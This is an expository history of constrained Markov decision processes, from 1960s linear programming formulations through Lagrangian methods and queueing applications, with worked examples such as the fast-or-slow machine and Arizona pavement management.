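# From operations research to deep safe reinforcement learning: a history of constrained Markov decision processes

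## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing actions one after another under uncertainty. The decision maker wants the highest expected reward and must keep one or more expected costs within stated limits. The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s and has a reward but no cost limits.

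In communication engineering, for example, a transmitter that always sends at full power raises the chance that each message gets through, which shortens delay, but it uses a lot of energy. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) formulate the choice of power as a CMDP in which the goal is to minimise the costs of delay, subject to limits on average and peak power. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) lists similar problems, including slowing an epidemic while keeping the economy productive, and balancing safety against efficiency and comfort in a self-driving car.

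### States, actions and policies

At each step of an MDP, the system is in some state $s$ (for the transmitter, say, the number of messages waiting) and the decision maker picks an action $a$ (a power level). The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Each step also yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and, in a CMDP, one or more costs $c_1(s,a), \dots, c_m(s,a)$.

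A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, classify policies by the information they use. In the widest class, the choice may be random and may depend on the whole history of states and actions. A Markov, or time-dependent, policy uses only the current state and the time step. A stationary policy uses only the current state, though it may still choose actions at random. A stationary policy that never randomises is called deterministic, and it can be written as a lookup table with one action per state.

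### Adding up rewards and costs

A run of the system produces a long sequence of rewards and costs, and there are three common ways to turn such a sequence into one number.

The discounted total gives less weight to later steps. For a policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and each cost has a total $V_{c_i}(\pi)$ of the same form. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of the same cost now. All the weights together sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so a designer who has 0.25 per step in mind should write a cost limit of 25 on the discounted total.

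The average total is the expected sum over the first $T$ steps divided by $T$, as $T$ goes to infinity. It suits systems that run indefinitely, when there is no reason to give earlier steps more weight than later ones. Altman and Shwartz use both the upper and the lower limit of this average, because it may not converge if the policy keeps changing.

The finite-horizon total adds up $H$ steps. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), every episode starts in the same state and lasts $H$ steps, and a policy is a list of $H$ rules. Each step has its own rule because the best action with one step left can differ from the best action with fifty left.

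Whichever total one picks, the CMDP is the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where $d_i$ is the cost limit for the $i$-th cost. A policy that keeps every limit is feasible.

### The fast-or-slow example

The smallest interesting CMDP has one state and two actions. Going fast earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 1, while going slow earns a reward of 4 and incurs no cost. The average cost may not exceed 0.25.

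Always going fast earns 10 per step, but its average cost is 1, four times the limit. Always going slow stays within the limit but earns only 4. A policy that goes fast with probability $p$ at each step earns an average of $4 + 6p$ at an average cost of $p$, so the best choice within the limit is $p = 0.25$, which earns 5.5.

Neither lookup table achieves this, which is the first difference from an ordinary MDP. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes that an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomise. In a finite CMDP with $n$ limits, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most $n$ states, a result that the 2020 blog post takes from Eitan Altman's textbook. A deterministic policy can also earn the same 5.5 if it changes over time,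 by going fast on every fourth step. Altman and Shwartz had studied such "time-sharing" policies in earlier work and found that, under suitable conditions, they can match the long-run frequencies of any other policy.

### A limit on an expectation

The costs in a CMDP are expectations over all of a policy's possible runs. Suppose the operator of the fast-or-slow machine randomises once, at the start, going fast forever with probability one quarter and slow forever otherwise. The expected average cost is again 0.25 and the expected reward again 5.5, so the policy is feasible and optimal. But one run in four has a cost of 1 at every step. By the definition above, this policy is as good as going fast a quarter of the time in every run, although an operator with only one machine would surely prefer the latter.

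The expectation also averages over starting states. The 2020 blog post gives an example with a left and a right state, in which only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$). Moving from left to right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, staying on the left has a reward and cost of 0, and starting on the right has a reward of 1 and a cost of $-1$. The expected cost may not exceed 0. If 80% of runs begin on the left, the best policy there is to stay with probability 0.75 and move with probability 0.25, because the negative costs from the other 20% of runs exactly offset the cost of those moves. If every run begins on the left, nothing offsets the cost of moving, so the policy must always stay. The best stationary policy therefore depends on where runs begin, whereas an ordinary discounted MDP has one policy that is best from every start.

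### Occupancy measures

A policy influences its reward in a tangled way, since each action also changes which states come up later. The tangle disappears if one describes a policy by where it spends its time. The discounted occupancy measure of $\pi$ is

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each pair of state and action. The shares sum to 1. To get the reward of a policy one multiplies each share by the reward of its pair, adds the products and divides by $1-\gamma$; costs work the same way. For average totals the occupancy measure is the ordinary long-run share of time, as in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020). For a finite horizon, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a separate probability for each step, state and action.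 In the fast-or-slow example the whole measure is just the pair $(p, 1-p)$.

Reward and costs are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy. This linearity lets a linear program solve a CMDP, and it also gives a short proof that discounted problems never need history-dependent policies. The proof in the 2020 blog post starts with the occupancy measure $\nu$ of any policy, which may depend on history. It then builds a stationary policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)$ divided by the total share of $s$. Under either policy, the time spent in each state equals the weight of runs that start there plus the discounted inflow from other states. Both policies satisfy the same balance equations, which have only one solution, so they have the same occupancy measure and hence the same reward and costs.

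Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses this fact. It fails if only lookup tables are allowed as policies. For example, the fast-or-slow machine then has only two occupancy measures, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

Restricting the choice to deterministic policies also makes the problem harder to compute. With randomised policies, checking whether any feasible policy exists only requires solving linear inequalities. With deterministic stationary policies the same check is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. The proof in the blog post turns a map of $N$ towns and one-way roads into an MDP, with towns as states and roads as actions, and gives a reward of 1 for each departure from the first town. The constraint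 requires exactly the discounted total that a traveller would collect by returning to the first town every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy satisfies this constraint only if it traces a tour through every town once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. This difficulty matters in practice because customers and regulators may not accept a decision made at random, and the post cites accountability and explainability as reasons to want deterministic policies.

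### Lagrange multipliers and the duality gap

A common way to handle a limit is to put a price on the cost. For a single cost with limit $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$ the limit has gone, and what remains is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, plus the constant $\lambda d$. In the fast-or-slow example, going fast is then worth $10 - \lambda$ and going slow is worth 4:

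| Multiplier | Fast, after the price | Slow, after the price | Best policy | Highest value of the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | always fast | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | always fast | 7.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | any mixture | 5.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | always slow | 6.25 |

Every number in the last column is at least 5.5, and this is no accident. A feasible policy has $V_c(\pi) \le d$, so its Lagrangian is never below its true reward, and the maximum over all policies can only be higher still. Each multiplier thus gives an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn. The duality gap is the distance between the lowest of these bounds and the best constrained value:

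$$\text{gap} = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)\; -\; \max_{\pi:\,V_c(\pi)\le d} V_r(\pi).$$

Here the lowest bound is 5.5, at $\lambda = 6$, and the best constrained value is also 5.5, so the gap is zero. The gap depends on which policies are allowed. If the machine must always go fast or always go slow, the lowest bound is still 5.5 but the best feasible reward falls to 4, so the gap is 1.5. For randomised policies the gap is zero under fairly mild conditions, and Altman gave one set of them in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the usual proof fails for deterministic policies because their occupancy measures do not form a convex set, but it uses a different argument to show that the gap is still zero for certain problems with continuous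 states and actions.

Even when the duality gap is zero, solving the Lagrangian problem with the right multiplier may not give the optimal policy. At a multiplier of 6, fast and slow tie, so always fast, always slow and every mixture of the two have the same Lagrangian value of 5.5, but only one of these policies is both feasible and optimal. A standard MDP solver given this multiplier may well return "always fast", which breaks the limit, or "always slow", which falls 1.5 per step short of the optimum. The 2020 blog post calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy". It compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe once the opponent can respond.

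Adjusting the multiplier over time does not automatically solve this problem, because the best response is to always choose fast when the multiplier is just below 6 and always choose slow when it is just above. In the post's simulation of a similar problem with one state and two actions, the policy keeps swinging between its two extremes when it reacts quickly and the multiplier reacts slowly. When the speeds are reversed, the policy settles on the right mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation.

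### Why state a limit at all

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and solve an ordinary MDP. This is reasonable in some cases. If the cost limit in the fast-or-slow example were 0, any penalty above 6 would give the correct policy, "always slow".

The difficulty with a penalty is finding the value 6, which depends on the rewards of the two actions and, in a larger problem, also on the transition probabilities, which the designer often does not know. The limit of 0.25 comes from a power rating or a regulation. The 2019 paper on the zero duality gap likewise notes that the relation between limits and weights is not trivial, and that stating the limits is often considerably simpler. A hand-set penalty also has to be revised when the rewards change, whereas the limit does not. If the reward for fast rises to 14, the two actions tie at a penalty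 of 10, and a machine with the old penalty of 6 will go fast all the time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues, in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, start from the practical problem that a single reward often leads to behaviour nobody foresaw in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error.

The reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, which would make separate limits redundant. CMDPs are a fairly direct counterexample if that reward must be a fixed function of state and action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a wider family of problems, which includes CMDPs, cannot be formulated with such a stationary reward. The counterexample does not apply if the reward's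 weights keep changing during learning, and many learning algorithms for CMDPs rely on such changing weights.

Those algorithms increasingly search over neural networks with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, which can represent only some stationary policies. The 2019 paper finds that the duality gap then depends on how good the parametrisation is. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) proves that an optimal stationary policy and a finite multiplier exist when the choice of policy is unrestricted, but notes that the parametrised class may not contain that policy. This raises the question of which classical results about CMDPs still hold when neural networks replace tables, and which of their conditions no longer hold.

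## Linear programming and the first constrained problems, 1960 to 1984

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that maximize a linear expression while satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities. George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method solves such problems, and in 1960 three authors showed how to write a Markov decision process as a linear program. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits d'Epenoux with the version for discounted rewards and de Ghellinck and Manne with versions for average rewards.

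Manne's main step, in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, was to choose as unknowns the joint probabilities that the system is in a given state and the manager takes a given decision. These probabilities are the average-reward occupancy measure of the previous section. The journal article, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), applies the idea to inventory control. Manne thought that linear programming might turn out to be an efficient alternative to the existing methods, and that the close link between two separate fields was interesting even if it did not.

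Linear programming added little for problems without cost limits. A companion note, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies* (1960), used the properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal policy never randomises, so the answer was still a lookup table from states to actions. The main alternative was policy improvement, which starts from any such table and keeps switching to better actions. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, showed that the simplex method is a kind of policy improvement if every policy keeps returning to all states.

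Dynamic programming, the usual approach to problems with a fixed number of steps, works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state separately. A limit on the total expected cost ties these choices together, because the cost allowed in one state depends on the costs incurred in the others. A linear program can include the limit as one more constraint. Derman and Klein (1965) made this argument in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, for problems with a fixed or random number of steps and many side constraints.

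Cyrus Derman had already used linear programs to find optimal rules in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962), and he devoted Chapter 7 of his 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, to side constraints. Kallenberg regards that chapter as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. In it, Derman proved that the long-run occupancy measure of any policy, even one that depends on the history, is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of lookup-table policies. The theorem also covers policies whose occupancy measures never converge as the run gets longer, because it holds for every limit point of those measures.

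### The program line by line

Write $x(s,a)$ for the long-run share of time on each pair of state and action. The constrained average-reward program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a} x(s',a) - \sum_{s,a} p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) = 0 && \text{for every state } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1,\\
& \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_i && \text{for } i=1,\dots,m,\\
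& x(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for every pair } (s,a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the average reward per step, with each pair's reward weighted by its share of time.

The second line is flow balance. In the long run, the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. If a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step while it runs, and a repair always takes one step, the share of time under repair must be a tenth of the share of time running.

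The third line, the normalisation, makes the shares add up to 1. For the machine, it fixes the shares at 10/11 running and 1/11 under repair.

The fourth line contains the cost rows, one for each limit. If repair has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0.1, the machine is within the limit, because 1/11 is about 0.09. The last line rules out negative shares.

The solution is a list of shares, and a controller needs a policy. The division from the previous section's proof about history-dependent policies recovers one:

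$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the system spends 0.4 of its total time in some state, and 0.1 of its total time going fast in that state, the policy should go fast there with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. When a state's total share of time is zero, the formula is undefined and any action will do, provided that the process is unichain (explained below).

The linear program also shows why an optimal policy may need to randomise. A linear program with a finite optimum has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and the number of positive unknowns at a corner is at most the number of independent equations. With $N$ states there are $N$ balance equations and one normalisation, but the balance equations add up to zero, so one is redundant and $N$ remain. If every policy keeps visiting every state, each state needs at least one positive share, so at a corner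 each has exactly one, and the policy is a lookup table with one action per state. Each cost constraint that holds with equality allows one more positive share, so the policy may have to randomise between two actions in some state.

In the fast-or-slow example, the unknowns are the shares $x_f$ and $x_s$. The machine has only one state, which it re-enters at every step, so the balance row reduces to $0=0$. This leaves

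$$\max\; 10x_f + 4x_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_f + x_s = 1,\quad x_f \le 0.25,\quad x_f, x_s \ge 0.$$

Without the cost row, the feasible region is the segment between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose corners are the two lookup tables. The cost row cuts this segment at $(0.25, 0.75)$ and creates a new corner there, where the reward is 5.5. The process is always in its only state, so dividing by the fraction of time spent there changes nothing, and the policy goes fast with probability 0.25.

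Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each row of the first. Here the dual minimises $v + 0.25\lambda$ subject to $v \ge 10 - \lambda$, $v \ge 4$ and $\lambda \ge 0$. Its solution is $\lambda = 6$ and $v = 4$, which again gives 5.5. The unknown for the cost row, $\lambda$, is therefore the Lagrange multiplier of the previous section. It is also the rate at which the average reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would add 0.06 to the average reward. In 1983 Kallenberg counted this kind of sensitivity analysis among the advantages of linear programming, along with the software that many firms already had. He added that, as far as he knew, no other technique could solve problems with additional constraints.

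### Unichain and multichain processes

Once the decision maker fixes a lookup table, the system moves between states with fixed probabilities, as a Markov chain. Some states may form a closed class, which the system never leaves once it enters and in which it keeps returning to every state. Any other state is transient, meaning that the system eventually stops visiting it. An MDP is unichain if every lookup table leads to exactly one closed class, perhaps with some transient states, as with a machine that always comes back to the same workshop. It is multichain if some lookup table leads to several closed classes, as with a robot that can lock itself into either of two rooms.

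Derman proved that in a unichain problem, the feasible region of the program without the cost constraints is exactly the set of occupancy measures of stationary policies. So if any policy satisfies the cost limits, some stationary policy is optimal, and the division recovers it from the program's solution. States with a share of zero don't affect this result. The states with positive shares are closed under the recovered policy, and the system must reach them from any starting state because there is only one closed class.

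This argument fails with two closed classes, because flow balance holds inside each class no matter how the total time is divided between them. If the robot stays in room A or room B forever, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy the balance equations as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. The true division depends on where runs start and how they reach the rooms, but the program includes neither. Its solution may therefore assign all the time to the more rewarding room even if some runs can never get there.

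*Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) removed the unichain restriction. Derman and Veinott knew from Derman's theorem that the possible occupancy measures are the weighted averages of the lookup tables' occupancy measures, but they had no list of inequalities describing this set, so they could not apply the simplex method directly. They used Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which needs no such list. It finds the best mixture of the lookup tables found so far, uses the dual variables from that solution to look for another table that could improve the mixture, and repeats.

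Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg, at Leiden University, supplied the missing inequalities. Kallenberg was Hordijk's first doctoral student there, and a remark in Derman's book had drawn them to the subject: nobody had yet published a satisfactory treatment of the occupancy program for several classes, even without cost limits. Denardo and Fox had proposed a pair of linear programs for that case in 1968. Hordijk and Kallenberg showed in 1979 how to read an optimal lookup table from it, and then added cost rows. Their constrained program keeps the unknowns $x(s,a)$, the objective, the flow balance and the cost rows, and replaces the normalisation by

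$$\sum_a x(s',a) + \sum_a y(s',a) - \sum_{s,a} p(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s,a) = \mu(s') \qquad \text{for every state } s',$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability that a run starts in $s'$ and the $y(s,a) \ge 0$ are new unknowns. One can think of $y$ as traffic before the system settles. Whatever starts in a state or arrives there in transit must either move on in transit or belong to the state's long-run share. Adding these rows over all states gives the old normalisation, so the shares still sum to 1, but now the program can only put time where runs can get to. (Veinott, as Kallenberg learned later, had known this description of the set since 1973.)

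### An example with no optimal stationary policy

The new program gives the right optimal value, but a stationary policy may not achieve it. Kallenberg shows this with an example that has three states. From state 1 the system can go to state 2 or to state 3. State 2 absorbs: once there, the system stays forever. In state 3 the decision maker can stay or move to state 2. Runs start in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16. Each step in state 2 earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns nothing. At the same time, the expected share of time in state 2 may not exceed 1/2. (Kallenberg also requires a share of at least 1/4, which plays no part in the solution.)

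There are four lookup tables:

| From state 1 | In state 3 | Long-run share in state 2 | Long-run share in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to 2 | stay | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| go to 2 | move to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| go to 3 | stay | 3/16 | 13/16 |
| go to 3 | move to 2 | 1 | 0 |

Randomised stationary policies do no better than the first row. If the policy leaves state 3 with any positive probability per step, every run ends up in state 2 and the share there is 1, which breaks the limit. So a feasible stationary policy must never leave state 3. The only remaining choice is how often to go from state 1 to state 2, and this brings the share to at most $3/16 + 4/16 = 7/16$.

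A time-dependent policy can raise the share of state 2 to 1/2. It always moves from state 1 to state 2. In state 3, it moves to state 2 with probability 1/9 at the first step and stays put from the second step on. The first step shifts $9/16 \times 1/9 = 1/16$ of the runs from state 3 to state 2, so the share of state 2 is then $7/16 + 1/16 = 1/2$.

Hordijk and Kallenberg's algorithm finds this policy as follows:

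1. Solve the larger linear program. In the example it gives a share of 1/2 to state 2 and 1/2 to staying in state 3.
2. List all lookup tables and compute the occupancy measure of each.
3. Find weights with which these measures average to the solution of the linear program. Here the weights are 8/9 on the first table and 1/9 on the second.
4. Imagine that the decision maker draws one table at the start with these probabilities and follows it forever. For each step and state, work out the probability of each action under this scheme, and use these probabilities as the policy.

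The fourth step explains the odd behaviour in state 3. A run that starts there has a 1/9 probability of following the second table, which makes it move. A run still in state 3 at the second step must be following the first table, which always stays, so the probability of moving is zero from then on.

As with the operator who randomises once at the start, the limit holds only on average over runs. Every run eventually stays in state 2 or state 3 forever, so its long-run share of time in state 2 is either 1 or 0. The limit of 1/2 therefore applies to the probability that a run is absorbed in state 2.

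*Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, which Hordijk and Kallenberg published in 1984, gives the algorithm for the general multichain case, where the optimal policy may have to randomise and change over time. Kallenberg had already called it unattractive in his 1983 monograph, because the number of calculations is prohibitive and time-dependent policies are inefficient in practice. The obstacle is the list of lookup tables rather than the linear program, which has at most twice as many unknowns as before. The example has four lookup tables, but a problem with 20 states and two actions in each has over a million, and every further state doubles the number.

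The two men therefore also looked for conditions under which a stationary policy is enough. Even when an optimal stationary policy exists, the division alone can fail to find it. Suppose the limit in the example is 1/4. The linear program gives a share of 1/4 to state 2 and 3/4 to staying in state 3. In its solution, the transit unknowns send all runs that start in state 1 to state 3, then move 1/16 of all runs from state 3 to state 2. The division uses only the long-run shares in state 3, which are all on staying, so the recovered policy never moves from state 3 to state 2 and earns only 3/16. A stationary policy that goes from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/4 and never leaves state 3 earns the full 1/4.

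Kallenberg's remedy is to keep the long-run shares and look for different transit unknowns. In any state that has both, the transit unknowns must divide among the actions in the same proportions as the long-run shares. These conditions form another linear system, and in the example its solution gives the policy that earns 1/4. If the system has no solution and the optimal shares are unique, no stationary policy is optimal.

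It would help to know in advance whether a problem is unichain, but Kallenberg cites a proof by Tsitsiklis (2007) that checking this is NP-complete.

Discounted problems avoid the difficulty, since they always have an optimal stationary policy. In the example with a limit of 1/2, the share of state 2 can be measured by the discounted occupancy measure with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that always goes from state 1 to state 2, and leaves state 3 with probability of about 0.0013 per step, then meets the limit exactly. But this policy eventually moves every run to state 2, so the long-run average share of state 2 is 1. In such a problem, a designer who wants to limit the long-run average can't safely limit the discounted total instead.

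### Maintaining Arizona's highways

The method found a large practical use in road maintenance. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a system that chose maintenance policies for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. A road section's state is its pavement condition, and the actions are the possible treatments. According to *20/30 Hindsight* (1996), a later article on the same network, a Markov process describes both the wear from traffic and weather and the improvement that each level of funding can buy. The linear program minimises the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards. In this report's terms, the reward is minus the money spent and the standards are the constraints.

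Such a standard is easy to write as a cost row. If each mile in poor condition has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.1 means that at most a tenth of the network may be in poor condition. A randomised policy is also easier to accept for a road network than for a single machine. An instruction to resurface cracked road with probability 0.3 can mean resurfacing 30% of the cracked miles. Across thousands of miles, the network's actual condition should usually be close to its expected condition.

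*A Statewide Pavement Management System* reports that the system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecasts savings of another 101 million over the next four years. These figures come from the system's builders; one of the paper's three authors worked for the Arizona Department of Transportation and another for a consultancy. Still, the department kept using such pavement management tools for many years. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, report that the original probabilistic approach had been adequate for its first purpose. The department changed to other software because it wanted to plan its maintenance operations with the same tools.

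### What the method needed

A linear program of this kind needs a finite table, with one unknown for each pair of state and action. The table grows quickly as the state description becomes more detailed. Ten measurements with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Kallenberg's monograph mentions linear programs for infinite models, but he restricted himself to finite ones because he wanted algorithms that end after a finite number of steps.

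The transition probabilities must also be known, since they are the coefficients in the balance rows. If they are wrong, the program can accept a policy that violates the constraints. The machine with a breakdown probability of 0.1 spent 1/11 of its time under repair, just within its limit of 0.1. If the true probability is 0.2, the share is 1/6 and the machine exceeds the limit, even though the program's solution satisfies every row.

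Finally, the designer has to fix a starting distribution, except in unichain problems with average rewards. In the unconstrained multichain program, any positive starting weights give a policy that is best from every starting state. With constraints, the best policy generally depends on where the process starts, as in the left-and-right example of the previous section, so Kallenberg makes the distribution $\mu$ part of the problem. Derman and Veinott had fixed a single starting state. Moshe Haviv later objected to the model because of this dependence.

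Sometimes the starting distribution is a fact, for instance if every machine starts out new. In other cases the designer chooses it, and so decides which runs may offset one another. Kallenberg's time-dependent policy meets the limit of 1/2 exactly for the example's starting probabilities. If every run starts in state 1 instead, all of them go to state 2 and the share in state 2 is 1, twice the limit. If every run starts in state 3, only a ninth of them move, and the policy gives up most of the reward that the limit allows. The designer also can't require the limit to hold from each state separately, because a run that starts in state 2 stays there under any policy, so the problem for that start has no solution.

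## Lagrangians, queues and Altman's synthesis, 1985 to 1999

In the 1980s, researchers began applying constrained MDPs to communication networks. A link that accepts more messages carries more traffic, but each message waits longer. In a survey of controlled queues, Stidham and Weber describe an improvement as either less congestion for a given throughput or more throughput for a given congestion. Both fix one quantity and optimise the other, as a constrained MDP does.

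In *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, Lazar (1983) showed that a window achieves the highest throughput under a limit on average delay. With a window, the sender transmits freely until a fixed number of messages are in transit, then stops. In *Optimality results for a simple flow control problem*, Ma and Makowski (1987) wrote a similar problem explicitly as a CMDP, with a limit on the average queue size, and solved it with Lagrange multipliers. Their optimal policy accepts messages up to a threshold and keeps the average queue size exactly at the limit.

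Limits became more important when networks began to carry several kinds of traffic. Altman recalls in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that telephony, data networks and cable TV had long been separate. Once voice, video and data shared one network, each needed its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput. Under the ATM (Asynchronous Transfer Mode) standard, a user could get a contract that guaranteed such bounds for a whole session. These bounds directly give the cost limits in a constrained Markov decision process.

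### Voice and data on one server

In *Optimal priority assignment with hard constraint*, Nain and Ross (1986) studied a single server shared by several classes of customers. The server must keep the average queue length of class 0 within a limit while minimizing a weighted sum of the other classes' queue lengths. Class 0 might be telephone traffic, which is useless when it arrives late, and the other classes might be data.

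A Lagrange multiplier on the class-0 queue length turns this into an unconstrained problem in which every class has a weight. The classical solution, the $c\mu$ rule, is to always serve the waiting class with the highest product of weight and service rate. This gives a static priority order in which class 0 moves up as the multiplier rises. At certain values of the multiplier, class 0 ties with another class, so the server may serve either first. Nain and Ross proved that the optimal policy under the limit is a static priority with some randomisation, which leaves only the randomisation factor to be found. They computed it for independent, geometrically distributed arrivals.

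A continuous-time version with two classes shows what the randomisation does. Suppose that voice packets keep the server busy a quarter of the time and data packets half of the time, with random (Poisson) arrivals and exponential service times of the same average length. A queue with load $\rho$ then holds $\rho/(1-\rho)$ packets on average, so the two classes together average $0.75/0.25 = 3$ packets under any rule that never leaves the server idle while packets wait. The priority rule only decides how the 3 packets divide:

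| Rule | Average voice packets | Average data packets |
|---|---|---|
| voice first | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| data first | 2 | 1 |
| voice first in 60% of busy periods | 1 | 2 |

If the limit for voice is 1, "data first" exceeds it and "voice first" makes data wait longer than necessary. The third rule chooses between the two by a coin toss at the start of each busy period and meets the limit exactly. It is optimal because one fewer voice packet in the line means one more data packet.

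### One dynamic program for each multiplier

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, gave a general method for problems with finitely many states, average rewards and costs, and one cost limit. They used averages because a communication system handles so many messages in a short time that discounting hardly matters. They assumed that the system can reach one particular state from all the others under every lookup table. This makes the problem unichain, so the starting state has no effect on the averages.

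For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the method solves the dynamic programming equation

$$J^\lambda + h(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big] \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $J^\lambda$ is the highest possible average of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and $h(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in $s$ rather than in a reference state. The equation is maximized separately for each state, so the solution gives a lookup table from states to actions.

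As $\lambda$ rises, the average cost of the optimal table falls or stays the same. The critical multiplier is the value of $\lambda$ at which this cost first comes within the limit. In the fast-or-slow example it is 6, where the cost drops from 1 to 0. In general, at the critical multiplier, one optimal table has a cost at or above the limit and another has a cost at or below it.

Beutler and Ross then mix these two tables by tossing a biased coin at every step. Both tables satisfy the equation with the same $h$, so the mixture is optimal at the critical multiplier too. Its average cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias meets the limit $d$ exactly. Write $R(f)$ for the average reward of this mixture $f$, and $R(u)$ and $K(u)$ for the average reward and cost of any other policy $u$. Since $f$ is optimal at the critical multiplier,

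$$R(f) \;\ge\; R(u) + \lambda\,\big(d - K(u)\big) \;\ge\; R(u) \qquad \text{whenever } K(u) \le d.$$

No feasible policy therefore earns more than $f$, even if it depends on the whole history.

A note added in proof strengthens the result by showing that it is enough to randomise between two actions in a single state. The higher-cost table can be changed into the lower-cost one by switching one state's action at a time. Every table along the way is optimal at the critical multiplier, because the equation has a separate maximum for each state. At some switch the cost crosses the limit, and the tables just before and after that switch differ in only one state.

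A small flow-control problem illustrates the method. At each step, with equal probability, either a message arrives or the link finishes sending one, if it has any. If the link accepts messages only while it holds fewer than two, it spends equal time with 0, 1 and 2 messages, so it holds 1 on average and accepts two thirds of arrivals. If the limit is three, it holds 1.5 on average and accepts three quarters. Raising the limit from two to three adds 1/12 to the accepted share and 1/2 to the average number of messages held, so the critical multiplier between the two limits is 1/6.

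Suppose the average line may not exceed 1.25, halfway between the two tables' averages. The tables differ only in what the link does with an arrival when two messages are present, so the coin matters only there. The right probability of accepting is 3/7. An even coin, chosen because the limit is the midpoint, would give an average of about 1.29 and break the limit. Beutler and Ross warn against this mistake in a footnote, noting that the long-run shares of a mixed policy are not, in general, the same mixture of the two tables' shares.

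### The Slater condition

The method requires the Slater condition, which holds when at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit.

Without such slack, the right multiplier may not exist. Suppose a machine has one state and can run at any speed $a$ between 0 and 1, with a reward of $\sqrt{a}$ and a cost of $a$. If the cost limit is 0, the machine must stand still. But its best speed is 0.0025 at a multiplier of 10 and 0.000025 at a multiplier of 100. The best speed is positive at any multiplier, because the reward per unit of cost grows without bound as the speed approaches 0. If the cost limit is 0.01 instead, a multiplier of 5 gives the correct speed.

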